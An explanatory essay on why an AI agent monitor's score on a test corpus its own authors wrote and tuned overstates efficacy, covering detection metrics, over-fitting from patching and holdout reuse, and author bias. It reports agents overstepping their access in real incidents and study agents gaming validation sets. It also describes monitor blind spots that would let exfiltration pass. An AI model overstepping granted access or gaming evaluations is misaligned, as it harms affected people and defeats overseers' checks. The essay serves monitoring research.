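# Whether a detector's results on a test corpus its authors wrote and tuned can support claims of efficacy

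## What a regression corpus is and what an efficacy claim says

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, edit files, read web pages or send messages for a user. An agent monitor is a detector that reads what the agent receives, says or does and flags or blocks what looks harmful. People who build monitors often keep a regression corpus, a fixed set of cases they re-run after every change to check that what worked before still works. Many write the cases themselves, and some publish the monitor's score on them as evidence that the monitor works.

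Because the monitor's authors chose the test cases and then adjusted the monitor until it handled them, its score on those cases does not estimate how it will perform on new ones.

*New Report*, in which the US standards institute NIST introduced its publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for tests of language models in general. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and its confidence interval is wider because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy requires treating the questions as representative of that population. Authors who invent their test cases have not sampled them from any population, and if they then patch the monitor against those cases, they give it an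 advantage only on those cases. A perfect score can therefore correctly report benchmark accuracy while generalized accuracy remains unknown.

### Agent monitors and the development loop

Monitors work on traces, each of which records the requests, tool calls and tool outputs of one agent session. Some monitors check each tool call before it runs, and others check the whole trace afterwards. Monitors come in three main forms.

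The simplest detector is a set of rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a guardrail as a predicate on the pending tool call, meaning a true-or-false test such as "does this command delete files outside the project folder?" A rule takes little compute and is predictable, but it covers only the cases its writer anticipated, and a rule that looks at one call at a time cannot catch a harm that the agent spreads over several calls.

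A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. The usual example is Llama Guard, a small language model that Meta trained to label text safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that wipes a disk will depend on the surrounding text, even though what matters is that the command is irreversible.

The third form is a general-purpose language model with written instructions about what to flag. Its authors must decide what the model reads, whether it remembers earlier steps, and whether it judges the conversation or the action. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when given less information.

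Real products combine these. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, which combines a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor in the company's coding agent. Fixed rules let harmless tools through, a probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions, and a prompted Claude model judges the riskier actions that remain.

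Whatever form the monitor takes, its authors run it on the corpus, read the misses and false alarms, patch it, and run it again. In a rule-based monitor the patch is a new pattern or an exemption; in a classifier it may be more training data or a different threshold; in a prompted model it is usually another sentence in the instructions. Authors also correct labels and drop cases they now consider unfair. All of this is tuning, which means any change to rules, prompts, thresholds, labels or cases that someone makes after seeing results on the corpus.

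The loop is good engineering practice. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide to automatic testing, recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a test for it and keep that test in the suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests, which start at a low pass rate and give a team room to improve, from regression tests, which check whether the agent still handles "all the tasks it used to" and should pass nearly 100% of the time. Both guides are about testing agents, but a monitor's corpus works the same way, and its score should be read against the expected pass rate. A regression suite normally scores 100%, so its score is informative when it drops.

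In an invented example, two engineers are building a monitor for a coding agent. They write 100 harmful traces, in which the agent leaks credentials, deletes data or switches off logging, and 100 benign ones. The first version of their monitor catches 70 of the harmful traces and flags 12 of the benign ones. They read the 30 misses. In one, the agent encoded a password before posting it to an outside server, so they add a rule for that encoding. One of the 12 false alarms was a nightly backup, so they exempt the backup server. After six weeks of such patches, the monitor catches all 100 harmful traces and flags no benign ones, and the engineers want to put "100% detection, zero false positives" on their web page.

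### The measures

The first version's results fit in a table of four counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful traces | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign traces | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, which is 70 of 100, or 70%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is one minus recall, or 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, which is 12%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so none of them changes if the engineers add more benign traces of the same kind.

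Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It uses the "flagged" column, 70 correct alerts out of 82, which gives 85%. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of harmful cases in the traffic, and the engineers set prevalence at 50% when they decided to write equal numbers of each. Suppose that one session in a hundred is harmful in real use. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 70 of them; 9,900 are benign and it flags 1,188. Precision is now 70 out of 1,258, or 5.6%, with the same monitor and the same two error rates. In symbols, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

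precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Many monitors output a suspicion score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the monitor raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent work. The operating point is the threshold or decision rule people use when they run the monitor, together with the resulting recall and false-positive rate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The engineers' first version outputs only yes or no, so a harmful trace outranks a benign one only when the monitor flags the harmful trace and passes the benign one, which happens in 0.70 × 0.88 = 61.6% of pairs. Another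 34.8% of pairs are ties, and half of that is 17.4%, so the AUROC is 0.616 + 0.174 = 0.79.

AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, and a monitor with a good AUROC can be useless at that threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that encounter planted instructions. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. The sample was two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The AUROC was also computed over single attempts, while each of the 38 cases pools up to ten, which may explain part of the gap. An operator using that alarm policy would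 still have caught none of these cases.

A detector's false-positive rate and sample size both depend on what is counted. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each attempt, and a harmless task involves ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm on the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, as Gao calculates. The same monitor can therefore be reported as having 5% false positives per attempt or 40% per task. Similarly, if the two engineers had produced ten of their harmful traces by changing the file names in a single story, those ten would succeed or fail more or less together. They would form one independent unit, which is a single case, or a group of related cases from the same source, that counts once in the statistics.

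### What an efficacy claim must name

An efficacy claim states how well a detector performs on new cases under stated conditions. A usable claim for the engineers' product might be that in September, on sessions of a coding agent with shell, file and web access, the monitor flagged 80% of those in which the agent sent credentials to an outside host, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary development sessions. If any of these details were left out, the 80% would mean little.

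An efficacy claim has to name the harmful behaviours because no one can measure recall on "harm" in general. The ready-made classifiers tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* had no category for an agent that follows a planted instruction, so high recall on their own hazard lists would not measure how well they detect that failure. The claim also has to name the agent and its tools because these determine what can go wrong and what the monitor can read. For example, an agent that can only search documents leaves a very different trace from one with a shell.

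Benign traffic is the easiest part for authors to leave out. A monitor that flags every use of administrator rights will look excellent if the benign cases are requests to summarise an email, but it will raise many false alarms if they come from system administrators' work. A stricter test uses matched benign cases, which resemble a harmful case in everything except the harm. If the agent in the harmful trace uses administrator rights to switch off logging, the agent in the matched case might use the same rights to restart logging at the user's request.

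An efficacy claim should state the operating point because a detector can easily raise its recall by flagging everything, which only the false-positive rate would reveal. It should also state the period because agents, users and attackers change. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that the performance of the statistical models doctors use to predict illness will naturally vary between places and periods, so nobody can prove that a model is always valid.

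Gao asks for more than these five things. His list of eight includes the burden of alerts and a comparator, which is a simpler method that the monitor has to beat. A comparator would be useful to the engineers too, since a short list of forbidden commands might catch most of what their monitor catches.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

The term "efficacy" comes from medicine, which distinguishes it from "effectiveness". Heather (2014), in *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, traces the usual definitions to a 1986 paper by Brian Flay. An efficacy trial tests whether a treatment does more good than harm under optimum conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests this under real-world conditions. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, phrase the distinction as two questions, "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?"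 A treatment that can work may still fail in practice, for example because patients skip doses or clinics run short of staff. *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* calls the resulting loss of benefit the "implementation gap".

For a monitor, optimum conditions mean complete logs, the intended settings and alerts that have their intended effect. In ordinary use, a log drops entries, a customer turns off a noisy rule, or an alert goes to someone who has stopped reading alerts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve. A monitor could flag every dangerous action to such a user and still prevent few of them.

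Published monitor figures usually imply efficacy, and they come from stored traces that someone scored under settings of their own choosing. But wording such as "blocks 95% of attacks" sounds like a report from the field. The medical analogy also favors monitors in one respect, because Flay defines efficacy by the good and harm done to people, whereas recall counts flags. Even an efficacy trial gives a finished treatment to patients who had no part in its design. The engineers' 100% doesn't meet that standard, because every trace behind it helped shape the monitor.

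### Four kinds of test

It is more useful to ask who wrote a monitor's test cases and whether those cases influenced the monitor than to ask whether it has been "validated", because that word doesn't establish which of these claims are justified. Collins and colleagues similarly object to the word in medicine because it suggests that a model has met a standard, when it may mean only that somebody ran a study.

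In an in-sample test, the authors score the monitor on the cases they used to build or tune it. The engineers' 100 out of 100 is an in-sample result. Medical statisticians call this "apparent performance" and expect it to be too high, often by a lot when the dataset is small. The practice persists. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* reviews the literature and identifies models whose published descriptions mention no separate validation set.

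A held-out set consists of cases that had no influence on the detector before someone scored it on them. The detector's authors can make one themselves. If the engineers had locked away 40 of their 200 traces on the first day and opened them only after the last patch, they could have scored the detector on 40 traces it had not been tuned on. Their idea of what a harmful trace looks like would still have shaped both the rules and the locked traces. Collins and colleagues similarly say that calling two random halves of one dataset independent is a misnomer, because both halves have the same source. If the engineers had then patched the monitor in response to a miss among the 40, those traces would have become in-sample like the rest.

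When other people write the held-out cases, the test begins to measure whether the monitor handles ideas of harm that its developers did not have. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline, makes a comparable distinction between new patient data collected later by the same investigators, typically with the same definitions and measurements, and data collected by other investigators in another hospital or country, sometimes with different ones. The strictest arrangement for a monitor is a sequestered set, which someone else keeps and the developers never see. The developers hand over the monitor and get back a score.

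The remaining kind of test is done in deployment, on the traffic the monitor was built for, and is the only one of the four that gives direct evidence of effectiveness. False alarms are fairly easy to count there because each one leaves an alert that a person can check. Misses leave no alert, so to estimate recall someone has to search the sessions that the monitor passed, and where harm is rare that means reading a great many harmless ones. Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls from its employees for measuring false positives, but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user had authorised. The company says the number is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it.

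## How tuning raises the score on the corpus

The two engineers' monitor went from 70% recall to 100% in six weeks, and part of that gain would probably carry over to new sessions. A rule that recognises one encoded password will also catch some others. The rest of the gain comes from fitting the monitor to these particular 200 traces, and it disappears when the traces change. The corpus score includes both parts without separating them. The size of the second part depends on what the engineers did, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the usual practices.

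### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose the engineers write 50 versions of the instructions for a prompted monitor, run them all on the 100 harmful traces and keep the version with the highest recall. Suppose also that every version has a true recall of 70%. Their scores will still differ, because 100 traces are only a sample. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* independent cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen version will score about 70 + 2.25 × 4.6, or 80%, on these traces and about 70% on new ones.

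With 1,000 harmful traces, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the top score is about 73%. The top score rises slowly with the number of variants. On 100 traces, it is about 77% with ten variants and about 85% with a thousand.

These figures assume that the variants make their errors independently, which overstates the inflation. Fifty versions of one prompt share a model and most of their wording, so they tend to miss the same traces. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves and the winner scores about 75%, because the engineers can only select on the part of the score that differs between versions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this argument and proves bounds that tighten as the candidate models agree more.

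This kind of selection is called the winner's curse. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study it for developers who use benchmark questions to search for a better prompt or program around a fixed language model. They separate two questions that the winner's score tends to blur together: which candidate did best on the sample, and what performance to expect on new data if someone runs the whole tuning procedure and deploys whatever it returns. In their method, the developer freezes a shortlist after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of cases, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, switching to this method could change whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default one.

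### Patching the misses

Choosing among variants of a detector doesn't involve reading the cases. The engineers in the example went further by opening the 30 missed traces and writing a patch for each.

Suppose the first version would have done as well in real use as it did in its first run on the corpus, catching 70% of harmful sessions and flagging 12% of benign ones. This is generous, since the engineers wrote the traces themselves. Each patch fixes the trace that prompted it. If the patches together also catch a fifth of comparable new misses, they recover six of the 30 that the first version would have missed in 100 new harmful sessions. Recall in real use is then 76%, while recall on the corpus is 100%. If the exemptions also remove a fifth of new false alarms, the false-positive rate in real use falls from 12% to 9.6%, while the rate on the corpus falls to zero.

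The fifth is an invented figure. In general, if the first-run recall is *r* and the patches catch a share *g* of new misses, true recall becomes *r* + *g*(1 − *r*), and recall on the corpus overstates it by (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*).

| Share of new errors the patches cure | True recall | True false-positive rate | Recall and false-positive rate on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 12% | 100%, 0% |
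| One in five | 76% | 9.6% | 100%, 0% |
| Half | 85% | 6% | 100%, 0% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 100%, 0% |

The last column is the same in every row because, once the engineers have patched every failure, their corpus score doesn't depend on how well the patches work on new traces. To find out which row they are in, they would need to test the detector on new traces, since re-running it on the corpus would give the same score.

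If one session in a hundred is harmful, a customer who runs the "one in five" monitor on 10,000 sessions will get 76 correct alerts and about 950 false ones, a precision of 7.4%. That is a little better than the first version's 5.6%, but far below the 100% a customer would expect from "zero false positives".

Even these figures leave out the harm that patches can do. Suppose each of the 30 new rules also fires on one ordinary session in a thousand. Together they flag about 3% of ordinary sessions, which is enough to cancel the gain from the exemptions. The corpus will contain a few such sessions, and the engineers will exempt those as well. But once they exempt the backup server, the detector will miss an agent that sends stolen files through it, and the corpus score will stay at 100% unless somebody thinks to write a trace of that attack.

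### Setting the threshold on the scored cases

The engineers can also use the corpus to choose a monitor's threshold. Suppose they set it just above the highest score among the 100 benign traces, so that it flags none of them. They report a false-positive rate of 0%. But if a new benign trace from the same source is ranked by score with those 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. It therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring highest and raising an alert, so the true false-positive rate is about 1% on average. If the engineers accept one false alarm and set the threshold just above the second-highest benign score, they report 1% and can expect about 2%.

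If a threshold gave no false alarms on the corpus but has a false-alarm rate of one percent in real traffic, more than half its alerts can be wrong, because nearly all sessions are benign. With recall at 70% and one harmful session in a hundred, 10,000 sessions produce 70 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of a similar habit. They estimated the error rate of a standard classifier with two adjustable settings on 13 benchmark datasets. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests each part with a model trained on the others. They compared choosing the settings once, using all the data, before cross-validation with choosing them afresh for each split, using only the training parts. Choosing them on all the data gave a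 lower estimated error rate on all 13 datasets. Most of the differences were a fraction of a percentage point. The estimate was 26.3% instead of 27.5% on a breast cancer dataset, and 3.7% instead of 4.3% on a thyroid dataset.

Those biases are modest, but they come from tuning only two numbers. A monitor with dozens of rules, a page of instructions and a threshold gives its authors far more to adjust. Cawley and Talbot also found that a related shortcut produced the most bias with the least reliable method of choosing settings. A heavily tuned monitor can therefore beat a lightly tuned one on a shared corpus just because it has over-fitted more.

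### Dropping or relabelling awkward cases

The engineers can also raise the score without changing the monitor. If they decide that ten of the 30 misses were unfair tests and delete them, recall rises from 70% (70 out of 100) to 78% (70 out of 90).

Correcting labels can bias the result even when the corrections are right, and this is harder to recognise as a problem than deleting failed cases. Suppose that ten of the 100 "harmful" traces are actually harmless, and that the monitor flagged seven of them and passed three, the same proportions as for the rest. The engineers read only the misses, so they find three wrong labels and move those traces to the benign side. Recall rises to 72% (70 out of 97), and the false-positive rate drops to 11.7% (12 out of 103). If they had checked every trace, they would also have found the other seven. Recall would then be 70% again (63 out of 90), and the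 false-positive rate would be 17.3% (19 out of 110).

So three correct decisions improved both figures, whereas correcting every wrong label would have left one unchanged and made the other much worse. The bias comes from checking only the labels where disagreement with the monitor lowers its score. It goes away if someone who cannot see the monitor's verdicts reviews all the labels or a random sample of them.

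### Why a held-out set wears out

Tuning cannot inflate the score in any of these ways on traces that the engineers set aside on the first day and used only once. It can then inflate the score if they look at the result, change something and score the same traces again.

Scoring many monitors on one held-out set is not in itself a problem. If the engineers fix *k* monitors before seeing any results, the chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, the bound gives 95% confidence that a single monitor's score is within 4.3 points of its true value, and the same confidence that all of 50 monitors' scores are within 6.2 points. The margin of error depends on *k* only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the engineers test more monitors.

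The guarantee no longer holds once earlier scores influence the next monitor, because that monitor is then not independent of the test cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this adaptive data analysis and show the danger with artificial data. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for columns that correlated with the label in the training half, and used the held-out half only to confirm that each correlation had the same sign there and was not too small. A vote among the 500 strongest surviving columns was more than 63% accurate on both halves, but no better than chance on fresh data.

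No single check inflated the score much. Each confirmed column matched the held-out labels slightly better than chance, but only by luck, and a vote of 500 of these columns combined their small accidental gains.

The analyst in that experiment could query individual columns, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that overall scores are enough to inflate a result. Its attack on a competition leaderboard submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote. The inflation grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden labels. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly inflated score, while the same guesses scored at chance on 8,000 other labels. With 100 cases, 50 random submissions are enough to produce an entry that scores about 65%.

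A developer who keeps every edit that raises the held-out score and discards the rest will keep some edits that raised it by luck, and these accumulate just as they would if the monitor were built from random guesses.

Over-tuning can also make the detector itself worse. Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each, about the size of a small home-made corpus, and used an optimiser to adjust a classifier's settings to improve a cross-validated score. The average true error fell at first but began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps, as the optimiser fitted the settings to quirks of the 64 cases. The average score improved throughout, so a developer could not have detected the rise from the score alone.

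### Two ways to make a held-out set last

Dwork and colleagues and Blum and Hardt propose similar solutions, which limit how much the developer learns from each look. Dwork and colleagues' method is called Thresholdout. A gatekeeper program holds the held-out set, and the developer sees only its answers:

1. The developer submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The gatekeeper computes it on the training set and on the held-out set.
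3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the gatekeeper adds a little random noise, it returns the training value. The developer learns only that the two agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget, which is the number of questions allowed to expose over-fitting. A developer can therefore ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them expose over-fitting. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

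Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a leaderboard. The organiser keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best score again, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are, so the published scores can reveal little about the hidden cases. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden cases, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Going from ten submissions to a thousand multiplies this bound by less than 1.5. On an ordinary leaderboard the worst-case error grows with √*k*, so the same increase in submissions multiplies it by ten.

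Neither method is much use to someone with 100 traces. By my calculation, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires more than a million held-out cases for 50 questions, a tolerance of ten points and a budget of one.

Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants in their proof for direct use. In their experiment, 10,000 cases were enough, but that is still a hundred times as many as the engineers have. The 2016 paper *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe over-fitting when the sample is small.

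The score is a less reliable guide to true accuracy when the corpus is small. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analyse a stricter Ladder in which the developer learns only whether the new version beat the best so far. With 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is within 2.4 points of the score at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. With 100 cases, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points.

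These guarantees also require that the developer never see the held-out cases. An engineer who reads a trace the detector missed and writes a rule for it has learned far more than a single score would reveal, so none of the bounds applies.

### The evidence that reuse does little harm

Researchers have reused the same test sets for years, but others who checked found much less over-fitting than the theory allows in the worst case.

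*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known check. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures closely, and found that existing classifiers were less accurate on them. Later classifiers lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Over-fitting should have had the opposite effect, because the designers of later classifiers had had longer to adapt to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also concluded that tuning on the test error had not led to over-fitting.

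Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a second body of evidence. Competitors see their scores on a public leaderboard as they work, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on cases it has kept private. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), whose study Bertran and colleagues summarise, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial over-fitting. Blum and Hardt's data from a photo-quality contest are consistent with this. After 1,785 submissions scored on 3,600 public cases, the leading entries did slightly worse on the public cases than on the private ones, and chance could explain the difference.

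A high score reached by tuning does not always carry over to new data. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated data, the team that came first on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had been adjusting parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also identifies competitions with large gaps between public and private scores. Bertran and colleagues report that Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed many automated searches for good model settings. Over-fitting to the selection score was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the search chose settings worse than the defaults.

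### Whether this carries over to a small corpus that people patch

The reassuring results come with explanations, and each explanation can be checked against the engineers' situation.

Of these, similarity between models applies best to monitors. Successive versions of a monitor resemble each other at least as much as rival image classifiers do, so choosing the best of 50 prompts will probably inflate recall by less than the ten points calculated above, though some inflation will remain with only 100 traces.

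Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best and so behave as if a Ladder were in place. But the engineers keep each patch even though one patched trace moves their recall by only one point and the standard error on 100 traces is 4.6 points.

The explanation also weakens when developers get more than one number back. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) consider benchmarks that report several criteria, so that a new model can be the best under one weighting but not another. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the test set must grow with √*k*, as it must under unrestricted adaptive use. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with submissions that sent each question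 at random to one of two models, followed by a majority vote. When the feedback showed only new record totals, the attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. When it showed task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure was 95.2%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. Still, monitor developers nearly always look at several numbers, such as recall for each type of harm and the false-positive rate.

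Bertran and colleagues propose and test a third explanation, which is that successful machine-learning strategies are short. Even if someone has looked at hundreds of scores, the resulting strategy is a few familiar choices that fit in a sentence, and a sentence cannot hold much information about the quirks of a test set. The researchers had AI agents develop models on eight tasks, most with at least 5,000 validation cases, while seeing only scores. Validation and held-out performance stayed close on all eight. The researchers then compressed each strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave it to a fresh agent that had never had access to the validation set. The fresh agent came close to or beat the original performance at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

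In a further experiment, the agents could read the individual validation cases and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the held-out one. The agents had often trained on the validation cases. Fresh agents working from a 128-token description could not reproduce the results at any of those 38 checkpoints, but they did so at 58 of the other 64.

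The researchers designed that experiment to provoke over-fitting, and for several tasks they used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels to make over-fitting more likely, so the results don't give a rate for ordinary work. But the conditions are closer to the engineers' loop than those in the ImageNet or Kaggle studies, because the engineers read every failure and continue until none is left. Their finished monitor also appears to fail the shortness test. The rule "Flag attempts to send credentials to outside hosts" fits in a sentence, but only without the monitor's 30 patches and 12 exemptions. A colleague who rebuilt the monitor from that sentence would have no reason to exempt that particular backup server.

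None of these studies tested a monitor on a hundred traces after someone had read and patched its failures one by one, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown. Even if the ImageNet result carried over, it would be of limited help to the engineers. Better classifiers stayed better on new images, which supports using an old test set to choose between models. But their accuracy fell, even though Recht and colleagues had copied the original procedure as closely as they could, and "100% detection" is a claim about the score itself rather than a comparison between monitors.

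## What changes when the same people write the detector and the tests

Suppose the two engineers had written 200 traces, run the first version of the monitor once, and published its 70% recall and 12% false-positive rate without patching anything. Tuning could not have inflated these figures, but customers would probably still get worse results, because the engineers' ideas about harm shaped both the monitor's rules and the traces.

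### How shared ideas raise an untuned score

Authors can only write test cases for harms they have thought of. Suppose those harms make up 60% of the harmful sessions their customers will face, and the detector catches 70% of those sessions but only 10% of the rest, since nobody wrote rules for them. True recall is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%. In general, if the authors' cases cover a share *c* of real harm, with recall *r* on that share and *u* on the rest, true recall is *cr* + (1 − *c*)*u*, but the corpus measures only *r*.

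Writing more traces of the same kinds doesn't help. With 10,000 of them, the standard error would fall below half a percentage point, but the estimate would still be 70% when the true figure is 46%.

Large, well-funded teams have the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) analysed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Both teams were testing agents rather than monitors, but a test corpus for monitors that either team had written a few months earlier would probably have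 lacked these cases too.

The authors also label the corpus by their own definition of harm. Suppose the engineers define a leak as sending credentials to an outside host, then write a rule and label traces by that definition. If an agent pastes a password into a public page on the company's own website, they label the trace benign and count the monitor as correct for passing it. An outsider would count a miss. If five of the 100 benign traces were like this and the monitor passed them all, correcting the labels would lower recall from 70% to 67% (70 out of 105). Results on the original corpus can show whether the code implements the engineers' definition, but not that the definition is too narrow.

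The rule for counting successes can also be wrong. Alkur, a developer who built a set of 513 labelled agent traces for testing monitors, at first counted any alert before the harmful step as a correct early detection. Under that rule, a coin flip reached an F1 of 0.88, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number and 1 is a perfect score. He then changed the rule so that only the first alert on the harmful step counted as correct and alerts on ordinary steps counted as false alarms. Under the new rule, random guessing scored 0.19.

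He found the mistake because he had included random guessing for comparison, but his other choices still affect the results. His monitor scored 0.84 when he gave it a narrow list of permitted actions and 0.18 when he gave it the full list. A prompted language model scored 0.67, so his monitor beats it with the narrow list and loses badly with the full one. The labels come from a single pass, without a second reviewer.

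Authors who write many traces from one template accidentally give the detector clues. If every stolen file in the corpus goes to the same invented host, a classifier can score very well by learning the host's name. The effect can be small. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* tested a classifier that read a language model's internal activations to detect agents told to collude. Its AUROC was about 0.60 to 0.66, and fell to 0.55 to 0.60 when the researchers held out whole scenarios from training.

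Staged misbehaviour also tends to be too easy to spot. *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts from the research organisation METR, includes both spontaneous misbehaviour and misbehaviour that researchers prompted. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. The spontaneous examples are more realistic, but they are few and lack diversity.

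Authors tend to leave legitimate work that looks suspicious out of their benign traces. If five of a corpus's 100 benign traces use administrator rights, a rule that flags every use of those rights has a false-positive rate of 5% on the corpus, but 40% for a customer whose IT staff use them in 40% of sessions.

### The replay corpus

*Six results from building agent containment*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes several of these problems in its author's own product, software for containing AI agents. He has a business in this field and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. Most of the results are unfavourable to his product, which makes them easier to believe than a high score would be, but they still come from his own tests.

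He rebuilt ten agent trajectories, or traces, from published reports on security incidents and scored his detectors on them. He had written both the traces and the detectors from the same reports, knowing what had happened. He calls every positive number "train-on-test", another term for an in-sample result.

One trace represents the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI's agents. It reduces the breach's 17,600 actions to sixteen steps, of which the detectors contained 13. The developer warns that this is "emphatically not 81% of the breach", because the sixteen steps are the decision points mentioned in the report. Investigators had already picked these out of the full record, which is much of a monitor's job.

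The traces of three Anthropic incidents show how much an author can change the result by changing the test conditions. When the developer didn't tell the monitor what the agent was allowed to do, the monitor contained none of the five harmful steps in one trace and none of the six in each of the other two. When he gave it an explicit list of permitted tools and a clear boundary, it contained four of five, four of six and five of six. He already knew from the reports what each agent had done, whereas an operator has to set the boundary before the session starts.

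One result did surprise him. He had predicted that his detectors would easily catch an agent that scanned about 9,000 targets, but without a declared boundary none of them fired. He had built them to detect privilege increases, reading of secrets and suspicious data transfers, and the scan involved none of these.

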